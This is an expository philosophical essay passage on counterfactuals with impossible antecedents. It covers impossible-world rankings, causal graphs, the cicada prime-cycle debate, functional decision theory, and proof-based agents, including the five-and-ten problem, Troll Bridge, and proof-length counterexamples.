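A similar argument applies to the long proof that A() is 5. Suppose a world contains the axioms used in the proof but not the conclusion. Then the proof has a first line that the world lacks. That line follows by a single rule from earlier lines that the world contains. For example, the world might contain "P" and "if P, then Q" but not "Q". A beginner could check that step, even though the whole proof may be too long for anybody to read.

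Nolan allows worlds that leave some questions undecided, and the missing line could be one of them. If any collection of sentences can be a world, then in one world A() is 10 and the program gets ten dollars, in another A() is 10 and it gets nothing, and a third contains only the sentence "A() = 10". Bjerring objects that the worlds then explain nothing about what follows from what. The closeness ranking alone would have to determine which counterfactuals are true.

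It is natural to rank such worlds by how many facts they change. Three facts matter here: A() is 5, the program gets five dollars, and the program always gets the amount it returns. Compare three worlds where A() is 10:

| What does the program get? | Does it always get the amount it returns? | Facts changed |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Yes | Two |
| $5 | No | Two |
| $5 | Yes | One |

The last world contradicts itself, but that no longer excludes it. It is the closest because it changes the fewest facts, so if A() were 10, the program would still get five dollars. A program that used this ranking would calculate that its output makes no difference to anything.

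Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno have proposed a more careful ranking, which Williamson quotes. The closer world is the one with fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one is the one that preserves more of the relevant implications between sentences. Williamson doubts that counting will work, since two worlds may each contain infinitely many conflicting sentences. Even if we count only the three facts in the example, the result depends on which of them are background facts. If all three are, the last world is still closest. If we leave out the fact that the program gets five dollars, the first and last worlds tie with one change each. The first is then closer because it preserves the implication from "A() = 10" to "the program gets ten dollars", and the program gets the answer it needs.

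So someone has to count the payment rule, but not the payment, as a background fact. Goodman had the same trouble choosing the background facts for his example of the dry match.

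## Can a false mathematical fact be confined by choosing what to hold fixed?

Goodman had no rule for choosing his background facts, but we can at least record the choice in advance by drawing a graph of dependence. Each point stands for a fact or a quantity. Arrows run into it from whatever determines it, and a rule gives its value. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the standard way of supposing that one of these values is different, which he calls an intervention.

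Suppose that when the air pressure drops, a ship's barometer falls and a storm follows, and that the captain stays in port if she sees the barometer fall. Today the weather is calm. To find out what would have happened if the barometer had fallen, we take three steps:

1. Set the barometer to "low".
2. Cut the arrow that runs into it from the air pressure.
3. Follow the arrows that lead out of it, and recompute whatever lies downstream.

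The captain stays in port, but there is still no storm, because no path of arrows leads from the barometer to the weather.

The same steps seem to work for the program that returns 5 on input 91. We draw one arrow from "91 is prime" to A() and another from A() to the money the program gets. Then we set A() to 10, cut the arrow from "91 is prime" and recompute the money. The program gets ten dollars, and 91 is still 7 × 13. There is no contradiction because we cut the only arrow that could have produced one.

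A barometer can stick, however, so a low reading on a calm day is possible, whereas no possible world contains a composite 91 and an A() of 10. Gallow would not allow this graph, since he requires every combination of values in a model to be possible. Anyone who uses the graph has to explain why we may cut that arrow and how we knew which arrows to draw.

### Giving 13 more factors

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017), in *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, argue that we can work out what would follow if a mathematical truth were false in the same way we work out what would have happened if someone had thrown a rock. They are concerned with explanation rather than choice. On a popular view, one fact explains another if the second would not have held without the first, and they want this view to cover cases where mathematics helps explain something physical.

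Their main example comes from the philosopher Alan Baker. Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 years and others of 17. Ecological conditions limit the cycle to between 12 and 18 years, and the explanation assumes that the cicadas have predators with regular cycles of their own. A 14-year cicada can coincide with predators whose cycles last 1, 2, 7 or 14 years, but a 13-year cicada only with those on cycles of 1 or 13. Prime numbers therefore give the best protection. If this is a good explanation, the first of these counterfactuals should be true and the other two false:

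- If 13 had the factors 2 and 6 as well as 1 and 13, these cicadas would not have 13-year cycles.
- If 12 had the extra factors 5 and 7, they would not have 13-year cycles.
- If 13 had the extra factors 19 and 23, they would not have 13-year cycles.

To evaluate the first, we have to suppose that 2 × 6 is 13. If we also keep the fact that 2 × 6 is 12, we get a contradiction. Baron and colleagues want to keep classical logic, so they recommend holding less of arithmetic fixed. We make the change, hold some of the rest fixed, and check for a contradiction. If there is one, we hold less fixed and try again, until we find the largest amount we can keep. If several amounts are equally large, we choose between them based on our interests.

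They answer Williamson's argument from 5 + 7 = 13 to 0 = 1 in the same way. Suppose John wore a green jacket to a photo shoot. Nobody would infer from this that if he had worn a blue one instead, it would have been green.

The procedure leads Baron and colleagues to an operation, ⊗, that matches multiplication except that 2 ⊗ 6 is 13. Like the addition table with one wrong entry, it raises the suspicion that we are no longer talking about the original operation. They reply that we can suppose the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture, to be true, and we can also suppose it to be false. One of these suppositions is impossible, but it would be strange if we were talking about the hypothesis in one case and only about the meaning of some words in the other. The reply shows convincingly that people can suppose false mathematics, but it doesn't show what would follow from it.

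Baron and colleagues carry the change into biology by holding fixed the correspondence between the numbers and the lengths of cicada life cycles in years. A period of 13 years then divides into six periods of two years, or two of six. A 13-year cicada meets predators with two-year and six-year cycles, so natural selection no longer favours 13. Extra factors for 12 only make a 12-year cycle worse, so they create no selection pressure away from 13. Extra factors of 19 and 23 make no difference either, because the ecological conditions rule out predators with such long cycles.

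Only the correspondence between numbers and cicada life cycles is held fixed. Numbers also describe gravity, and if a change in arithmetic turned the inverse square law into something like an inverse cube law, there would be no galaxies and therefore no cicadas.

Baron and colleagues also draw a graph of the case, in which each point is either true or false. One point represents the claim that 13 and 17 share no factors with 2 or 3. Arrows run into it from "13 is prime", "17 is prime" and a general fact about primes. If we set the claim to false and cut those arrows, the cicadas don't evolve their actual cycles. Removing the predators with a two-year cycle gives the same result by the same method, and Baron and colleagues stress that the method doesn't distinguish the mathematical change from the other one. But after the mathematical change, "13 is prime" and the other two facts are still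 true in the graph, and together they imply the claim we made false, so the graph stays consistent only because nobody draws that conclusion.

### What the cicadas would meet

The operation ⊗ isn't what the three steps would give if we drew the graph in the most obvious way. As with addition, each entry in a row comes from the previous one, here by adding 2. If arrows run along the row, an intervention on 2 × 6 cuts the arrow from 2 × 5 and changes every later entry:

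| n | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 2 × n | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| 2 ⊗ n | 10 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 18 |
| Later entries recomputed | 10 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 |

Suppose each row lists the years when a two-year predator appears. In the ordinary row, the predator meets a 13-year cicada in years 26, 52, 78 and so on. With ⊗, it also appears in year 13, but one extra meeting would hardly affect evolution. In the last row, it appears in odd years from year 13 on, so it meets the 13-year cicada in years 13, 39 and 65, no more often than before, and never meets a 14-year cicada. The cicadas might still give up their 13-year cycle, but because 14 had become safer rather than because 13 had become dangerous.

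Baron and colleagues get a better result by applying the change to every interval of 13 years. Each interval then contains six two-year periods, so the predator is there each time the cicadas emerge. But two such intervals make 26 years and contain twelve two-year periods, even though 2 ⊗ 12 is still 24. Baron and colleagues know that contradictions like this remain, and they recommend ignoring any that don't bear on the question, as we ignore how Suzy could have moved her arm without throwing the rock. They say we "push the lump in the carpet away from the area we care about". But this contradiction is hard to ignore, because the explanation depends on what happens to cicadas over many cycles.

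### Kasirzadeh's objections

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, attacks the proposal in three ways. She begins with a short calculation:

2 ⊗ (2 ⊗ 3) = 2 ⊗ 6 = 13
(2 ⊗ 2) ⊗ 3 = 4 ⊗ 3 = 12

She concludes that 12 = 13 and that the change is therefore inconsistent. This follows only if ⊗ is associative, meaning that brackets make no difference, and a defender can answer that it isn't. ⊗ is still a consistent operation, like the altered addition.

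However, this defence has a serious drawback, because associativity again fails infinitely often. Kasirzadeh also points out that it is no longer a theorem that every number above 1 has exactly one prime factorisation, since 2, 2 and 3 now multiply to 12 or 13 depending on the brackets. Baron and colleagues had said that ⊗ preserves the theorems of multiplication, apart from any disruption caused by changing the factors of 13. She is right that they never say how large that disruption is.

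According to Kasirzadeh, Baron and colleagues refined the procedure in 2020 so that it holds fixed the mathematics upstream of the altered fact, which that fact depends on, and lets what is downstream change. She replies that this doesn't help, because her calculation uses only 2, 3 and 4, which come before 12 and 13 when we build up the numbers. Her reply depends on whether the associative law is upstream. If it is, she has her contradiction. But we might think the law is downstream, because PA proves it from the rules for addition and multiplication, and in that case it can fail. Those rules must then be upstream, and they already fix 2 × 6 as 12, so someone still has to decide where to break them.

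Her second objection is that Baron and colleagues rely too heavily on biology. The counterfactual about 19 and 23 is false only because they hold the actual ecological limits fixed. If a 13-year life could contain a 23-year period, she suggests, those limits might have been different too. This seems the weakest of her points, because every counterfactual relies on some background facts. The claim that a match would light if struck, for example, relies on the presence of oxygen.

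Kasirzadeh is more persuasive about the choice of ⊗. She suspects that Baron and colleagues chose it because it gives the answer they wanted. The number 13 could also fail to be prime by having 1 as its only factor, in which case a 13-year cycle would be even safer and the cicadas would keep it. That takes one change to the factors of 13, whereas adding 2 and 6 takes two, so by a simple count it is the smaller departure. Baron and colleagues can answer that their counterfactual is specifically about 13 having the factors 2 and 6. But they also want to say that the cicadas have 13-year cycles because 13 is prime, and for that they need a reason to ignore her alternative.

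To some extent they admit this. They assume that the counterfactuals in good mathematical explanations are true, and work backwards to what we would have to hold fixed. When they ask what justifies holding one correspondence fixed and not the others, they "pass the buck" to whoever defends the explanation. Lewis also fitted his ranking to counterfactuals that people already accepted, so the method isn't disreputable. But it is little use to an agent, who needs the counterfactuals to find out which option is best.

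Kasirzadeh prefers to hold mathematics fixed and vary the biology. If ecological conditions had limited the cycle to between 14 and 16 years, there would be no 13-year cicadas, and this counterfactual explains the actual cycle without any false arithmetic. Similarly, a program could imagine a flipped transistor while holding A() = 5 fixed. This would suit a causal decision theorist, but not someone who wants the program's copies to change too.

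### Setting the output of a decision

Yudkowsky and Soares do want the copies to change. Their functional decision theory, like Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory, gives the output of the agent's algorithm a point of its own in the graph. Causal decision theory, in Pearl's notation, recommends the act a with the highest value of

E(V | do(Act = a)),

where V is the payoff, E stands for its expected value and "do" marks an intervention. Functional decision theory intervenes on F, the output of the agent's decision algorithm on its present input, and recommends the a with the highest value of

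E(V | do(F = a)).

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, arrows run from F to the agent's act and to the prediction. Another arrow runs to the prediction from a chance event, which makes the prediction accurate with probability 0.99. The prediction determines whether the closed box contains $1,000,000, and the box and the act together determine the payoff.

A causal decision theorist sets the act and cuts the arrow into it from F. The box isn't downstream of the act, so taking both still comes out $1,000 better. A functional decision theorist sets F instead, and both the act and the prediction follow:

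| F | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

The agent takes one box, and it doesn't change its mind even though it can now be almost sure that the closed box is full. To evaluate taking both, it has to set F to "take both" and recompute the prediction, and the box is then probably empty. The agent thinks only that a good predictor of the algorithm would have predicted something else if the algorithm had a different output, not that its act sends a signal back in time.

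Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent's imagined scenarios to notes on scratch paper, which can be crude as long as they help the agent choose. This approach does not rank impossible worlds.

### What the theory takes for granted

Ideally, the theory would include an operation that takes any mathematical statement and works out how things would be if it were true. Yudkowsky and Soares say it is unclear how to define one, so they assume the agent already has the graph. They call working out such graphs from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory, and they aren't sure Pearl's framework is adequate for it.

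They are still fairly optimistic, because the agent doesn't have to evaluate every counterpossible. It only has to answer questions like "How would this predictor's prediction change if my algorithm had a different output?", and that may be easier. People seem to manage it, since they can often tell when somebody is predicting them and allow for it. Mathematicians also reason comfortably from "the twin prime conjecture is false", although this may well be a contradiction. (The conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.)

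The comparison with mathematicians is only partly helpful. They can suppose that the conjecture is false because they don't know whether it is, and an agent that is still deliberating doesn't know its own output either. But mathematicians mostly want to know what a supposition implies, and a false mathematical supposition implies everything. The point about prediction is better. If an agent knows that somebody is studying its code to guess its choice, it has a good reason to draw an arrow from F to the guess, even without a general theory.

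The theory's advice depends on that arrow. Yudkowsky and Soares show this with a version of the gum example, where a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also usually gives them cancer. If we rename "take one box" as "refrain" and "the box is full" as "no cancer", the probabilities in Newcomb's problem become the probabilities in this one. A causal decision theorist can use the same graph for both problems, but a functional decision theorist needs an arrow from F to the prediction and none from F to the cancer, and so takes one box and smokes. The agent can't tell from the probabilities alone which graph to use.

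Experiments can help with causal arrows. We can push the barometer down by hand on many calm days and see whether storms follow. But nobody can make 13 composite to see what the cicadas do, and Baron and colleagues acknowledge that the obstacle isn't only practical. In both proposals, somebody who already understands the example draws the graph. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this would be much harder for an agent whose only description of the world was in terms of molecules. It would have to find the algorithms in that description and separate them from the hardware that runs them.

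### When is it the same algorithm?

Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would recognise a copy of its algorithm if it were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. No program can decide for every pair of programs whether they always give the same output, because such a program could also solve the halting problem. An agent may not need to settle every case, but it could easily miss one that matters.

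For Yudkowsky and Soares, two physical systems depend on a function if they both compute it, even if their designs differ. This improves on altering one step of a program, because the program that looks 91 up in a stored list of primes computes the same function as ours, so it shares the point A() and also returns 10.

But the definition may connect too much. Suppose a predictor puts $100 in an envelope if she expects our program to return 10. She knows the code, so she tests whether 91 is prime. A mathematician who has never heard of the program runs the same test and puts $100 in a second envelope if 91 is prime. If both tests share a point with A(), the graph implies that returning 10 would fill both envelopes, as though the program could make 91 prime for the mathematician. If returning 10 should fill only the predictor's envelope, then computing the same function isn't enough to connect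 a test to A(), and the graph has to take account of why she ran hers.

A defender could say that a test for primes is hardly a decision. A realistic agent compares its options, and nobody is likely to repeat that long calculation except to copy or predict the agent. This is probably true and would make these cases rare, but it doesn't determine which envelope should follow when such a case arises.

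Baron and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing each point in their graph themselves. "13 is prime" can stay true there while 13 shares a factor with 2, because the two claims are separate points. This is acceptable in a diagram that explains a single fact, but copies and predictors follow A() only if the agent has put them on the right point.

### Predictors who make mistakes

To represent mistakes in a graph, Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma who makes the same move as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. They draw arrows into the opponent's move from A() and from a source of randomness. The agent should cooperate because, with the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is better when the opponent matches the agent's move more than 75% of the time.

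Most real predictors would use a rough model of the agent, which is neither a copy of its algorithm nor a coin toss. Soares and Fallenstein say it's difficult to give a general account of how such a model would change along with the agent's output.

A predictor's track record doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose one predictor is right 99% of the time because she simulates people's reasoning. Another is right just as often because she has noticed that people in brown shoes nearly always take one box and other people nearly always take both. The second prediction is like the lesion, so F should have no arrow to it, and the agent should take both boxes.

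An agent that can't tell which predictor it is facing can divide its confidence between the two graphs. Suppose the prediction follows F perfectly with probability s and otherwise depends only on shoes. Taking one box then raises the chance of the million by s and costs $1,000, so it is better whenever s is above 0.001. A rough idea of the graph is therefore good enough in Newcomb's problem, but the same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma requires s to be above one half.

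The cicada graphs have no counterpart to this, because every point in them is either true or false. Baron and colleagues do allow the correspondence between numbers and the world to be looser than an exact match, in which case the world has to change less when the mathematics changes.

### Which way do the arrows point?

Given the program's code, "91 is prime" and "A() = 10" imply each other, so logic alone doesn't determine which way the arrow between them should point. If we drew it from A() to "91 is prime" and set A() to 10, 91 would become prime, and the change would spread to every calculation that depends on whether 91 is prime. We draw it the other way because the program tests the number before it returns anything, and because it's absurd that its output could make a number prime. Both reasons are good, but the first depends on how somebody wrote the code, and the second is already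 a judgement about what would have been different if A() had been 10.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain dependence in a similar way. They imagine a scribe who writes down whatever a calculator in Paris displays. They say that what she writes depends on the output because she would have written something different if the output had been different. For a scribe and a physical display, that counterfactual can rest on ordinary causes. But for A() and a distant copy, the graph was supposed to help us evaluate that same counterfactual. This is close to the circularity Goodman found in his rule about background facts.

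In their shorter paper, Soares and Fallenstein say that we would need a better idea of how "changing" one logical fact can "affect" another. They also point out that if we had such an idea, we could do without the graph. We could write the agent's whole environment, including copies and predictors, as a single program that contains the agent's algorithm, and ask directly what that program would return if A() were different.

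## Can proofs tell an agent what would follow from an action it will not take?

If the agent and everything around it form one program, an obvious way to find out what follows from A() = 10 is to look for a proof. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that does this. It has the code of its environment, E(), which runs the agent's own algorithm A() somewhere inside it and returns an outcome. The agent then chooses as follows:

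1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Start with the best outcome, o, and check for each action a whether PA proves "if A() = a, then E() = o".
3. Take the first action that has such a proof.
4. If no action has one, repeat step 2 with the next-best outcome. If no outcome works, take the first action on the list.

When the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the possible outcomes are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Neither action provably leads to 3. But PA proves that if A() is "cooperate", then E() is 2, because the code of E() uses A() for both moves. So the agent cooperates.

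If someone has written a copy of this agent in another programming language, and PA can prove that the copy's output always matches A(), the search takes the copy into account. Nobody has to draw a graph for the agent or tell it which other machines run its algorithm.

The agent could not run on a real computer, because no program can always tell whether a statement has a proof in PA. Soares and Fallenstein assume that the agent gets the right answers, since they want a definition of the best choice rather than a practical method. Even then, the agent can compare only actions whose outcomes can be proved in PA. That rules out environments that involve chance, and perhaps those where other agents are searching for proofs about this one.

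A more basic problem is that in PA, "if P, then Q" means only that P is false or Q is true. So once PA proves that A() is not 10, it also proves every conditional that begins "if A() = 10". These conditionals are much weaker than counterfactuals, and the method works only if the agent finds ones that agree with the counterfactuals it needs.

### A program that always returns Low

Soares and Fallenstein show how easily this can fail. Suppose returning High leads to an outcome worth 3, Med to 2 and Low to 1, and we use the algorithm to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. PA proves that this program doesn't return Med, so it also proves "if A() = Med, then E() = 3". If the algorithm checks Med before High, it reports that Med is the best action.

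The algorithm does better when it analyses itself. Suppose PA proved that the agent would not take some action a. PA would then also prove that a leads to the best outcome, so the agent would take either a or another action that provably leads to that outcome. If PA proves only truths, the agent can't take a. It therefore takes the other action and, because it actually takes that action, gets the best outcome. If PA doesn't rule out any action, there are no misleading proofs of this kind.

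So the agent can judge its own actions correctly even though the same method fails on a much simpler program. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling and doubt that the implications of "A() = a" are the right way to make sense of counterpossibles.

### Why ten dollars can seem to be worth nothing

A slightly different agent can go wrong about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss the five-and-ten problem, where an agent can take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. The universe, U(), returns whatever the agent returns. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

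*If A() = 5, then U() = x, and if A() = 10, then U() = y.*

If the agent finds a proof where x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the five dollars, even though ten is more.

The explanation uses Löb's theorem. In symbols, with □P for "PA proves P", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This is surprising because PA's proofs are supposed to be trustworthy, so one might expect PA to prove the statement for every P.

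Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. The same holds for PA with an extra axiom. Suppose PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", and add the axiom "P is false" to PA. The enlarged theory proves that P is not provable in PA. But if PA can't prove P, then adding "P is false" to PA doesn't produce a contradiction. So the enlarged theory proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. "P is false" therefore contradicts PA, which means that PA proves P.

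Now let P be "if A() = 5, then U() = 5, and if A() = 10, then U() = 0".

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent then finds a proof where x is 5 and y is 0, so it returns 5.
3. The universe returns the same, so U() = 5 and the first half of P is true.
4. A() is not 10, so the second half of P is also true, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning uses only the code of the two programs, so PA can prove it.
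6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the five dollars.

Löb's theorem comes in only at step 6, where it turns "P would be true if it were provable" into a proof of P. (Because the agent's search has a limit, a full proof needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

This reasoning contains no error, and P is true. The agent goes wrong by treating "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" as a reason to leave the ten dollars, when that statement is true only because the agent leaves them. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. They point out that more thought doesn't help, and that the agent never sees what would have happened because it never takes the ten dollars.

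Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids this trap because it considers the best outcome first. It finds a proof of "if A() = 10, then U() = 10" and takes the ten dollars. It couldn't take the five because of a spurious proof that doing so led to ten dollars. If it took the five, the "if" part of the proven statement would be true, so it would really get ten dollars. Spurious proofs can only make an action look bad to an agent that then doesn't take it.

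An agent that looks for short proofs first would also take the ten dollars here. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that spurious proofs can be short too. If we replace U() with a program that takes many more steps to reach the same result, a straightforward proof has to cover the extra steps, but the spurious one barely gets longer. Uncertainty often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%.

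An earlier post, *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, calls these conditionals "silly" counterfactuals, as opposed to "serious" ones, and admits that nobody can say exactly how the two differ.

### Doing what you have proved you won't do

Spurious proofs work by showing that the agent won't take some action, so one remedy is to make that impossible to prove. Before doing anything else, the agent checks whether PA proves that it won't take some action, and if so, takes that action immediately. This rule is usually called "playing chicken with the universe".

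Suppose PA proved that the agent wouldn't return 10. The rule would then make the agent return 10, and PA could prove that too by following the run, which would make PA inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it never proves that the agent won't take an action. Having the rule in the code prevents such proofs, even though the agent never uses it.

It also stops the five-and-ten argument. Suppose again that PA proves P, and that the agent checks 10 first when it applies the rule. From the code of U(), PA proves that if A() = 10, then U() = 10. But P implies that U() would be 0 in that case, so PA proves that A() is not 10. The rule then makes the agent return 10, it gets ten dollars, and P is false. PA therefore no longer proves that P is true if provable, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

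Benson-Tilsen, in *UDT with known search order*, shows that for a class of simple agents that know the order in which they search for proofs, playing chicken is the only way to guarantee optimal behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein's agent does something similar without a separate rule. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, PA would also prove that this action led to the best outcome, so the agent would have a reason to take it.

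Demski and Garrabrant also discuss a looser version, in which the agent occasionally takes every action at random. If it can't predict when this will happen, it can learn from experience what the actions lead to. But an action may have different consequences when the agent takes it unpredictably. They imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A single random theft might benefit the agent because the interviewer couldn't foresee it, but if the agent had a policy of stealing, the interviewer would see it in the code and hire somebody else.

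### The troll under the bridge

Playing chicken creates its own problem, which *Troll Bridge* describes, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a river. It gets 10 if it crosses the bridge safely and 0 if it wades through the stream instead. A troll will blow up the bridge only if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", in which case the agent loses 10. In the simplest version, that means the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

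The agent first plays chicken. If that doesn't determine its action, it takes the action for which PA proves the highest payoff, and it doesn't cross if there is a tie. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

1. Suppose PA proves C, and that the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent may have crossed because PA proved that it wouldn't. Otherwise, it crossed because PA proved that crossing pays 10. But PA also proves C, so in that case too it can conclude that the agent doesn't cross.
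3. Either way, PA proves that the agent doesn't cross. The chicken rule then makes it cross, and PA can prove that as well, so PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
5. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can prove this by going through the same steps, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

The agent now has a proof that crossing yields −10 and a proof that not crossing yields 0, so it wades through the stream. But if PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the troll would have left the bridge alone if the agent had crossed.

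Staying off the bridge is defensible for this agent, because it acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would blow up seems wrong. If it used C as a counterfactual, it would be treating the consistency of arithmetic as dependent on whether it crossed the bridge.

In a probabilistic version, the decision itself looks wrong. The agent gives every theorem a probability of 1 and takes the action with the highest expected payoff, except that it crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of that exception. A similar argument makes the agent certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses. It would then refuse to cross even if the explosion had a payoff of -0.000001 and a safe crossing were still worth 10. We would expect a sensible agent to risk such a small loss.

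*Troll Bridge* also claims, without giving the proof, that an agent that learns over many rounds could cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then stop crossing when it discovers the argument.

A commenter on the post thinks the reasoning is sane, because the agent would cross only if it had proved that crossing was a good idea. That would require proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. The reply compares this with chess. Suppose you can see a checkmate in four moves that begins by putting your queen in danger. It would be odd to reject the move because only poor players risk their queens, so if you played it you would be a poor player and would fumble the checkmate. You have to work out what the move leads to before deciding whether it is a poor one.

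Another commenter seems right to distinguish what an observer should infer from what the agent needs to know. If you know the agent's code and see it step onto the bridge, you should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent needs to know what its crossing would cause. *Troll Bridge* compares the refusal to cross with the smoking lesion. An agent that refuses to smoke because smoking is a sign of cancer and one that refuses to cross because crossing is a sign of inconsistency both treat their own acts as evidence.

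An agent that reasons with a small physical miracle has no trouble with the bridge, because the miracle moves its legs and leaves PA consistent. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes that this "easy" solution is open to any decision theory with its own notion of counterfactuals, whether physical or logical. But physical counterfactuals don't work for someone who wants the agent's copies to change along with A(). That person needs logical counterfactuals, which the proofs were meant to supply.

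### Counting the steps to a contradiction

Perhaps the agent should look at how long the proofs are as well as whether they exist. Take the program that returns 5 on input 91. A proof that the program gets ten dollars if A() = 10 needs only the rule that it gets whatever it returns, which takes a line or two. A proof that it gets nothing if A() = 10 must first refute A() = 10 by following the program through its divisions by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The first proof is much shorter, and it gives the answer we want.

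Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, conjectured that if the shortest proof of "if A, then C" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "if A, then not C", then C really would be true if A were. Any refutation of A immediately gives a proof of "if A, then not C", so for C to pass this test, the shortest proof of "if A, then C" must also be much shorter than any refutation of A.

This idea is attractive because it doesn't require impossible worlds, a weaker logic, or a decision about which axiom of arithmetic fails. The contradiction is still there, but it doesn't matter as long as reaching it takes a long enough proof. The idea also fits the example of P = NP, because the argument from "P = NP" to the failure of much of our cryptography is short, while any refutation of P = NP is likely to be very long.

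Comparing proof lengths is less useful when the supposition is easy to refute. If a program's whole code is "return Low", then PA can refute "A() = High" in a step or two, and almost any consequence can be proved about as briefly as its denial. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* suggests this may be a good thing. A mathematician can say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, because its known proof is very long, but much less about suppositions that fail almost at once. The post also mentions an exception to this pattern, which is that before Bertrand Russell discovered his paradox in set theory, mathematicians mostly reasoned sensibly from axioms that led to a contradiction within a few lines.

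### Eisenstat's counterexample

The conjecture is false. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an example by Eisenstat, which is closely related to the troll's bridge. The agent can return 1 or 2, and the universe pays it as follows:

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| A() = 1 | 10 | 0 |
| A() = 2 | 5 | 5 |

The agent returns 1 if PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10", and otherwise returns 2. Since PA is consistent, it seems the agent would get 10 if it returned 1.

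But PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0. To see why, let T be PA with one extra axiom, which says that A() = 1 and U() is not 0. We can reason in T as follows:

1. The agent returns 1 and doesn't get 0. By the universe's code, PA is therefore consistent.
2. By the agent's code, it returns 1 only if its search succeeds. So PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 10".
3. PA can check that the search succeeds, so it also proves that A() = 1. It therefore proves that U() = 10.
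4. Since PA is consistent, it doesn't also prove "if A() = 1, then U() = 0".
5. That statement is exactly the denial of T's extra axiom. If PA can't prove the denial, adding the axiom to PA produces no contradiction, so T is consistent.

T has now proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. Its extra axiom therefore contradicts PA, and PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0.

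PA does not prove the opposite, that if A() = 1, then U() is not 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including the statement the agent is looking for, and the agent would then return 1 and get 0. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so if PA proved that the agent never gets 0 by returning 1, it would also prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

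So "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" has a proof, and the alternative statement has none. The first therefore counts as having the shorter proof, however we measure length. According to the conjecture, this means the agent would get 0 if it returned 1. The same proofs imply that PA would be inconsistent in that case. The agent in fact returns 2 and gets 5.

If the conjecture should apply only when both statements have proofs, we can change the example so that they do, by letting the agent consider only proofs up to some length n. The argument that returning 1 yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. Any proof that returning 1 yields 10 must be longer than n, because otherwise the agent would find it and return 1. PA does have such a proof, which works through the whole search, shows that the agent returns 2, and concludes that anything follows from A() = 1. For a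 large enough n, the proof of the wrong answer is therefore far shorter.

According to the counterexample post, the problem is in step 2, which infers from the agent's returning 1 that its search succeeded. The search leads the agent to return 1, so this step reasons from an effect back to its cause. The inference is valid, but in Pearl's method we cut the arrow from the search to the action before we work out any consequences.

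It is also a backtracking argument, like the one about Jim and Jack's quarrel, because it relies on the claim that if the agent returned 1, it would have to have found a proof. Lewis's ranking usually excludes such arguments, but proof length gives no reason to exclude this one, since the step from the agent's output back to its search can be as short as the step from its search to its output.

### Does it matter which axioms we start from?

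*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to rescue the conjecture by adding an axiom. Outside observers who say that the agent would get 10 are assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. So the post starts from PA, "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". These contradict each other, but the proof that U() = 10 now takes only a few lines, because we can read the payoff directly from the universe's code. Proving that U() = 0 apparently requires proving Gödel's theorem along the way. The shorter proof now gives the answer that seemed right.

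This worked for Eisenstat's example, but an update at the top of the post says he has a counterexample to the new version as well. The post limits its claim to an outside observer's counterfactuals and doesn't say what an agent that used them to make decisions would do.

Even where the repair works, the result depends heavily on the axioms. The two programs are the same in both versions, but with one more axiom the agent would supposedly get 10 instead of 0.

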